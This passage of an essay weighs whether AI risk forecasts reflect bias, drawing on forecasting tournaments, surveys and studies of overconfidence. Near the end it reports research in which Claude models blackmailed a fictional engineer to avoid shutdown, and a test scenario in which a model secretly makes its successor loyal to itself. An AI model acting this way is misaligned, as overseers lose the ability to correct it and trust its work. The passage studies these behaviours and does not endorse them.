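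Comparing someone's predictions with what happened is a much better way to question their judgement than listing biases. Here the comparison gives good reason to discount Pinker's expectations about what AI will be able to do, but less reason to discount his other arguments. A very intelligent system might still have to wait months for the results of an experiment, and a system more capable than any human need not want to harm anyone. Alexander needs separate arguments on those points, because the improvement in GPT models doesn't settle them.

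Pinker's longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the extinction scene from "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote. An AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones kill the survivors. The scenario is a fair target for criticism, because a detailed story can feel more probable than a bare claim even though each added detail makes it less probable. But Pinker also writes that the scenario's most likely year, 2027, was only about six weeks away. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to become as capable as humans, and even in their story the killing comes three years later.

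### A doubt from inside

Much of the worry about superintelligence developed on the online forum LessWrong. In a post there, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) suggested that the community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as it did in June 2025. Valentine, who had been part of the community since 2011, didn't deny that AI was dangerous but was concerned about the tone, which seemed "excited and transfixed by the horror".

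Valentine's parents had lived through predictions of unbreathable air, population collapse and the millennium bug, and his father thought people were projecting their fear of death onto the world. Valentine suggested a variant, in which some very intelligent people might carry a distress from early infancy that they can express only by describing the world as horrifying. When they met, they would confirm one another's horror without comforting anyone, so their descriptions would get worse. To outsiders, the danger would always seem imminent and growing.

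Valentine admitted that a community free of this problem would have trouble proving that it was, and that anyone confident in the technical arguments could reasonably ignore the theory as a hard-to-falsify distraction. The post offers no evidence that people who worry about AI had unhappier infancies than anyone else. The 2028 date was meant to make up for this by giving everyone a test to agree on in advance.

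In the first reply, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, pointed out a flaw in the test. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they didn't expect anything terrible by 2028 either. If, in January 2028, AI is far more capable, the warnings are louder and everyone is still alive, that would fit both Valentine's theory and the theory that the danger is real but still some years off. Another commenter predicted that both sides would consider themselves vindicated.

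Katja Grace, who studies expert opinion about AI, has suggested a bias that is easier to check, because a reader can look for it in a written argument without knowing anything about the writer. She tentatively guesses that people who think about AI risk treat any nonzero force as unlimited. If a pause on AI can't last forever, they count it as lasting no time, and if a regulation can't stop every dangerous project, they call it worthless.

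### What people gain by warning

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, focused on incentives rather than emotions in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch. Besides the commercial motives that critics attribute to AI companies, Ng described several that apply to individuals. Fearmongering, he argued, is an easy way to get attention and lets a developer or legislator play the saviour. It can also create customers for a business that helps AI companies comply with new rules, and Ng saw such a conflict of interest in a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California.

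Ng also described how a mild opinion might become an extreme one. Someone says that AI has dangers, gets a little attention or praise, and makes a stronger statement next time. After a few rounds, the person feels obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said. Ng says he has seen this happen but gives no cases. One could check this by comparing what people said before and after they became well known, but AI also became much more capable over the same years, which would make an honest person's warnings stronger too.

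Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a related accusation about predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019). Taylor described an organisation that said such AI was probably coming within 20 years, and that it had to keep many of its reasons secret because publishing them would help someone build it sooner. A colleague of Taylor's admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove. Taylor argued that predictions of imminent AI attract money and that people who doubt them have less to gain by speaking up.

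Taylor was right that this kind of secrecy should make outsiders trust a prediction less, regardless of what happened next. Developments over the next seven years supported the short timelines more than the doubts about them. The 20-year period doesn't end until 2039, but by late 2026 hardly anyone could call the prediction absurd.

People who make the charge about incentives can face the same charge. Ng openly and strongly favours open-source AI, which heavy regulation might restrict. Alexander mentions that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried about extinction and runs a $3 billion AI company.

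*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) examines a campaign against people who warn about AI. After Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 drew enormous attention, many accounts on X began attacking such people as a "doomer cult", as woke or as the paid agents of big companies. Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine became much more common just after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to industry-affiliated political groups such as Leading The Future.

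Johnston concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings, and that some prolific critics, including a few on the left, have no known links to the industry. Johnston chose the accounts because they were pushing the attacks, so the collection can't show what share of all criticism comes from people with a stake. The sudden rise is also weak evidence of coordination, since sincere critics would have reacted to the same news in the same week. The posts do show that people with money at stake amplified the criticism heavily, which is roughly what Ng said about the warnings.

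### "Moods with decimal points"

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade was greater than 10%. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the engineer Jake Gold objected that listeners take such figures for expert estimates, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Pinker called Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points". *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire of their exchange, gave Pinker a point for the phrase.

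Hubinger's number is not unusual. In 2024, Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Alexander reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

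Critics of such surveys point out that knowing how to build an image classifier doesn't make someone good at forecasting humanity's future. Researchers who worry about AI may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about its dangers. Some may have no probability in mind until they are asked for one, and then write down something that sounds reasonable. Answers can also depend heavily on wording. In the previous survey, which Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when asked the nearly equivalent question of when every occupation could be automated, they gave a date almost 70 years later, 2116.

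These are good reasons not to treat 10% as a measurement. The survey still helps answer the charge about incentives, since academics get no fame, investment or regulatory favours for answering a questionnaire.

### Forecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better forecasts by having participants defend them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 80 experts on various catastrophic risks and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction in forecasting tournaments. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams, some of which mixed experts with superforecasters, and could revise their answers.

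The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The experts may be biased toward pessimism, since people who think a danger is serious are more likely to spend a career on it. But the gap doesn't prove this, because the superforecasters' track record is a poor guide to how well they can forecast a technology that might change how the world works. They earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolve within a year or two, in a world where things usually stay much as they are.

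The institute also asked members of the public about the risk, some in percentages and some in odds of "1 in" some number. The estimates given as odds were lower by orders of magnitude. A likely reason is that small risks are awkward to write as percentages. A chance of one in a million is 0.0001%, and someone who means "very unlikely" will probably write 1%. Odds are not neutral either, because they invite people to write large round numbers. The result strongly supports Pinker and Gold on the general public, but less so on superforecasters, who practise distinguishing small probabilities.

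In a 2023 follow-up on the source of the disagreement, 11 people sceptical of the danger and 11 concerned about it spent eight weeks reading and arguing. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups looked for questions that would settle the matter by 2030, such as whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Answering even the best of these questions would have closed only a small part of the gap.

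The two sides were surprisingly close when asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave about a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction or some other drastically bad outcome for humanity, and the concerned group gave about 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how quickly it would change things.

### Being right about speed

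When the institute scored the questions from the 2022 tournament that had come due by 2025, it found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025.

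Whether this should make anyone more afraid depends on why they were calm. A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 can be split roughly into two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI arrives in time) × P(catastrophe, if it does)

Suppose one superforecaster reached 0.4% by giving powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving in time and a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. If recent progress raises the chance of arrival to 90%, the risk becomes 3.6%, slightly above the experts' median. Another superforecaster might have reached the same 0.4% from an 80% chance of arrival and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. If that person became certain that powerful AI would arrive in time, their estimate would rise only to 0.5%.

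The scores test only the first part of the calculation. The experts did better on speed, which gives some reason to prefer their judgement about AI in general, but someone can predict benchmark scores well and still misjudge what AI systems will do with their abilities. The scores do count clearly against the version of the pessimism charge that says fear led the experts to exaggerate how fast AI would improve, because their forecasts were too low.

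### Where a belief comes from

Rejecting a belief because of how someone came to hold it is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A man may fear flying because of a film he saw as a child, but his plane could still have a faulty engine. Ng ends his letter with a similar caution, writing that other people's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about the substance "ultimately carry the most weight".

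The origin of a belief does matter when the belief is the only evidence available. Most people can't check Hubinger's reasoning, so they rely on his expertise, and they would have less reason to do so if they learned that his 10% estimate came from a community that rewards alarm. But that would only return them to the view they held before they heard the number. It wouldn't show that the risk is 0%. Likewise, learning that an AI executive is confident because confidence raises money removes a reason to feel safe, but it isn't itself evidence of danger.

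## When optimism is useful, and who bears its costs

People sometimes do better with a bias than without it, although calling them biased usually implies the opposite. A mistaken belief can lead someone to compete or persevere where an accurate one would have held them back. In Bénabou's model of shared denial, part of the benefit is a feeling of hope. Other researchers have looked for material gains.

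### How overconfidence can spread

In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) imagine two rivals who come across a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that rival gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each incurs a cost c, and the stronger one takes the prize. If neither claims it, neither gets anything.

Rivals misjudge each other's strength. Write θ_i for the true strength of one rival and θ_j for the true strength of the other. Rival i claims the prize if

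θ_i + k > θ_j + ν

Here ν is a random error in judging the opponent, equally likely to be +ε or −ε, and k is a bias in judging oneself. Someone with k = 0 judges their own strength correctly, and someone with a positive k is overconfident. The average payoff is

E = p_W(r − c) − p_L c + p_O r

where the three probabilities are those of winning a fight, losing a fight and taking the prize unopposed.

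Suppose the prize is worth 2, a fight costs 1 and the error is 1 in either direction. If the difference in strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the equations give these average payoffs per encounter:

| | Against accurate rivals | Against overconfident rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (k = 0) | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident (k = 1) | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Overconfidence does better than accuracy against either kind of rival. Half the time, the error makes an opponent look stronger than they are, and an accurate person walks away from some prizes they would have won. A bias of 1 exactly cancels that error. The other half of the time, the bias adds to the error and leads to some hopeless fights, but the losses from those fights are smaller than the gains from the extra prizes.

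Overconfident individuals therefore take over the population, and each individual's average payoff falls from 0.66, when everyone was accurate, to 0.52, because fights now break out in 48% of encounters instead of 17%. An individual who became realistic alone would do even worse, with a payoff of 0.33.

With this two-valued error, an overconfident population is the only stable outcome when r/c is greater than 3/2. Below 1/3, underconfidence prevails. In between, overconfident and underconfident people can coexist, or an accurate population can survive if the errors are small. When Johnson and Fowler let the errors follow a bell curve instead, overconfidence prevailed whenever r/c was above about 0.7, so it can be advantageous even when the cost of a fight exceeds the value of the prize. The best amount of bias also grew with uncertainty about rivals. They expected overconfidence to be especially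 common with novel and complex technologies, where people have the most trouble judging what they face.

The model leaves out bluffing because its players cannot see how confident a rival is. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) added bluffing in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* and found that it brought a clear but risky advantage, while overconfidence could harm the overconfident player.

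More seriously, the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the contest, because the cost c covers only the two rivals. If every fight also burned down a neighbour's house, the payoffs in the table would stay the same, but the neighbours would lose nearly three times as many houses once the population became overconfident. If rivals could shift part of their own costs onto the neighbours, c would fall, r/c would rise and overconfidence would spread more easily.

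### Overconfident chief executives

Testing this in companies requires a way to identify overconfident executives. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2010) used a measure that the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate had based on stock options, which let executives buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Chief executives can't sell these options, and much of their wealth already depends on the company, so a cautious one should cash them in after a large rise in the share price. The measure counts executives as overconfident if they kept options that were at least 67% in profit and had five years left to run. Like the study of mortgage managers' houses, it is based on what people did with their own money. Inside knowledge doesn't seem to explain the choice, since executives who kept their options did no better than if they had cashed them in and bought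 a stock market index fund.

Galasso and Simcoe studied 290 large American firms and 627 chief executives between 1980 and 1994. The arrival of an overconfident chief executive was associated with a 25% to 35% increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Firms with such executives spent more on research and got more patents for each dollar spent. The association was stronger in more competitive industries.

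In the explanation Galasso and Simcoe favour, executives can lose their jobs if an innovation fails. Overconfident executives underestimate that danger and take gambles that realistic ones would refuse. Shareholders can bear a failure more easily because they can own many companies. Unlike in the contest over a prize, overconfidence may therefore harm the executive and benefit other people.

Overconfident executives may not be the cause of greater innovation, since an adventurous board may pick an adventurous chief. Galasso and Simcoe therefore looked at 28 cases in which an overconfident executive took over from someone the measure had not classed as overconfident. Citation-weighted patents rose 55% more after these changes than after other changes of executive. But 28 cases is a small sample, and patenting may already have been growing faster at those firms.

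The measure also couldn't classify 323 of the 627 executives. Some had served too briefly, and others ran companies whose shares never rose by 67%. Overconfident executives whose companies did badly are therefore likely to be missing from the classified group.

More patents don't necessarily make a company more valuable, either. Malmendier and Tate found that executives who were overconfident by the same measure tended to make mergers that destroyed value. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh) found that from 1993 to 2003, firms with overconfident executives innovated more only in industries that were already innovative. Overconfident executives' firms had more volatile returns, but their sales and profitability were no lower. Board supervision may matter too. *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?* (Kraft, Dickler and Withers, 2023) found that overconfident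 executives produced the most breakthroughs under boards with both expertise and power. They produced fewer under powerful boards without expertise than under boards with little of either.

### The hiding hand

The best-known argument for useful ignorance comes from large public projects. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) begins with a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh. The mill got about 85% of its raw material from a kind of bamboo that flowers once every 50 to 70 years and then dies. The bamboo flowered a few years after the mill opened. The managers imported pulp for a while, then arranged to collect bamboo from villages across the region and began experimenting with faster-growing plants.

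Hirschman argued that people underestimate how well they will cope with trouble because they can't foresee their own creativity. If they saw all the trouble in advance, they would turn down projects they could complete. Underestimating the trouble by a similar amount offsets this mistake. The trouble also has to come late, after people have put in so much money and prestige that they will work hard to save the project. Hirschman acknowledged that they might then keep spending on a failing project, and wrote that knowing about the trouble in advance would have been unfortunate in "some, though not all" of the cases.

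The mill turned out to be a poor example. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) points out that even Lavagnon Ika, who defends Hirschman, called the mill "a disastrous development failure".

Planners with ordinary optimism bias underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. Hirschman's planners underestimate both, so their costs should exceed the forecast, but their benefits should exceed it by even more. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested this prediction with data on 2,062 large projects in 104 countries. On average, costs were 39% above forecast and benefits 10% below. Only 327 projects had figures for both, and 22% of those fitted Hirschman's pattern. One was a German light-rail line between Karlsruhe and Bretten, where costs were 78% above forecast and benefits 158% above.

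This is strong evidence against the claim that the hiding hand is typical, but it doesn't show that the other 78% of projects were mistakes. Suppose planners expect a project to cost 100 and bring benefits of 200. With the average errors among the 327 projects, it would cost 153 and bring benefits of 178. That project would count against Hirschman even though it would still be worth building.

The successes also don't show that ignorance was necessary, since someone might have built the light-rail line even with an accurate budget. We can't tell how often ignorance helps without knowing how many good projects planners abandoned because they saw the difficulties clearly, and a database of finished projects can't include those.

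A smaller test found the opposite. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, examined 43 dams and found the helpful hiding hand in 33% of them and the harmful one in 21%. Gains from the first group totaled $11.3 billion, and losses from the second totaled $2.3 billion. The groups contained only 14 and 9 dams, and all had passed the World Bank's appraisal, so the result may not apply to other projects.

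Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, accused Flyvbjerg of testing a straw man. Ika asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects from memory, and found the hiding hand four times as common as cost overruns combined with disappointing benefits. Flyvbjerg replied that people remember their projects too favourably, and that Ika had counted four of the seven possible ratings as success, so random ratings would have classed 57% of the projects as successes. Ika also wanted to include projects' wider benefits, but Flyvbjerg cited a review of transport research in which such benefits, where they existed, typically added only 10% to 20%.

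Planners who overlook a difficulty are usually risking other people's money, even when the difficulty leads to a good result. Officials who hide difficulties on purpose, trusting that someone will solve them later, also keep taxpayers from deciding whether to take that risk.

### Altman's advice on self-belief

In his 2019 essay *How to Be Successful*, Altman wrote that the most successful people he knew "believe in themselves almost to the point of delusion". In a longer extract quoted in Lui's *Sam Altman on self-belief and willfulness*, Altman explained that people without self-belief find it hard to have contrarian ideas about the future, which he said create most of the value. He added that people should balance self-belief with self-awareness.

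Flyvbjerg and Sunstein use entrepreneurs to explain the problem with this kind of evidence. Even if every successful founder you know is extremely optimistic, you can't tell whether optimism helped, because the founders who failed may have been just as optimistic. The advice could still be good for some people, since a founder who fails may lose a few years and some savings, while one who succeeds can become very rich. But it is career advice, so it is weak evidence of how Altman judges the dangers of AI.

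### Can gloomy text make AI misbehave?

Another argument for optimism about AI is that pessimism might be self-fulfilling. AI models learn from text that includes stories and articles in which AIs deceive people or resist being switched off. A model might learn that AIs behave this way and then do the same. If so, people who warn about AI could be making it more dangerous.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training small language models from scratch on different text, then giving each model thousands of scenarios with a good and a bad option. In one scenario, based on a passage in "AI 2027", the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The researchers had generated training documents about AIs in situations similar to some of the scenarios, and kept the other scenarios separate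 to see whether any effect would carry over.

| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, scenarios with related documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about bad AIs had a small effect that didn't carry over to the other scenarios. The effect also disappeared after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and this model then made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues found other ways of adding such documents that did have a lasting effect. Removing text about AI helped, but their filter also removed neutral discussion, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to removing pessimistic text.

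Documents about good AIs had a much larger effect, and it lasted. After the later training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, these were small models choosing between two written options, which is very different from a capable system acting on its own.

Anthropic found something similar in its own, much larger models. In earlier tests, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and hadn't prepared the models for situations where they could act. They think the models treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned about AIs from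 science fiction. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

The researchers generated clearly fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them specifically about blackmail, and found that training on them reduced misbehaviour. Training on a larger set, which combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results support the idea that models learn from how texts portray AI. They are weaker evidence that evil AIs in fiction caused the blackmail, because good examples could help whatever the cause.

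Neither experiment is a reason to make optimistic forecasts. A story about an AI that accepts being shut down gives a model an example to follow, even if the story's author expects a catastrophe. People use forecasts to decide how much danger to prepare for, so if a forecast that AI will probably be safe is wrong, they may prepare too little. The experiments give little reason to stop issuing warnings, either. The best-behaved model in the Tice experiment was also trained on all the ordinary gloomy text, and a developer can add good stories to its training data without changing what anyone else publishes.

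### Helpful, beneficial or accurate

There are three separate questions about optimism: whether it helps the person who has it, whether it helps society, and whether it makes a forecast more accurate. Suppose a founder thinks their company has a 60% chance of success, when similar companies succeed 20% of the time. Suppose also that the founder's confidence attracts better staff and raises the real chance to 25%. The founder may be better off for being confident, but an investor who relies on the 60% figure will still think success is more than twice as likely as it is.

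Whether society gains depends on how much success would help other people and how much failure would hurt them. If the founder and a few willing investors bear the losses, a society with many overconfident founders might get useful inventions at little expense to everyone else. If failure could injure people who never agreed to the risk, the same five-point improvement might not be worth it. In that case, the people deciding whether to allow the project need someone whose job doesn't require believing in the company to estimate the harm.
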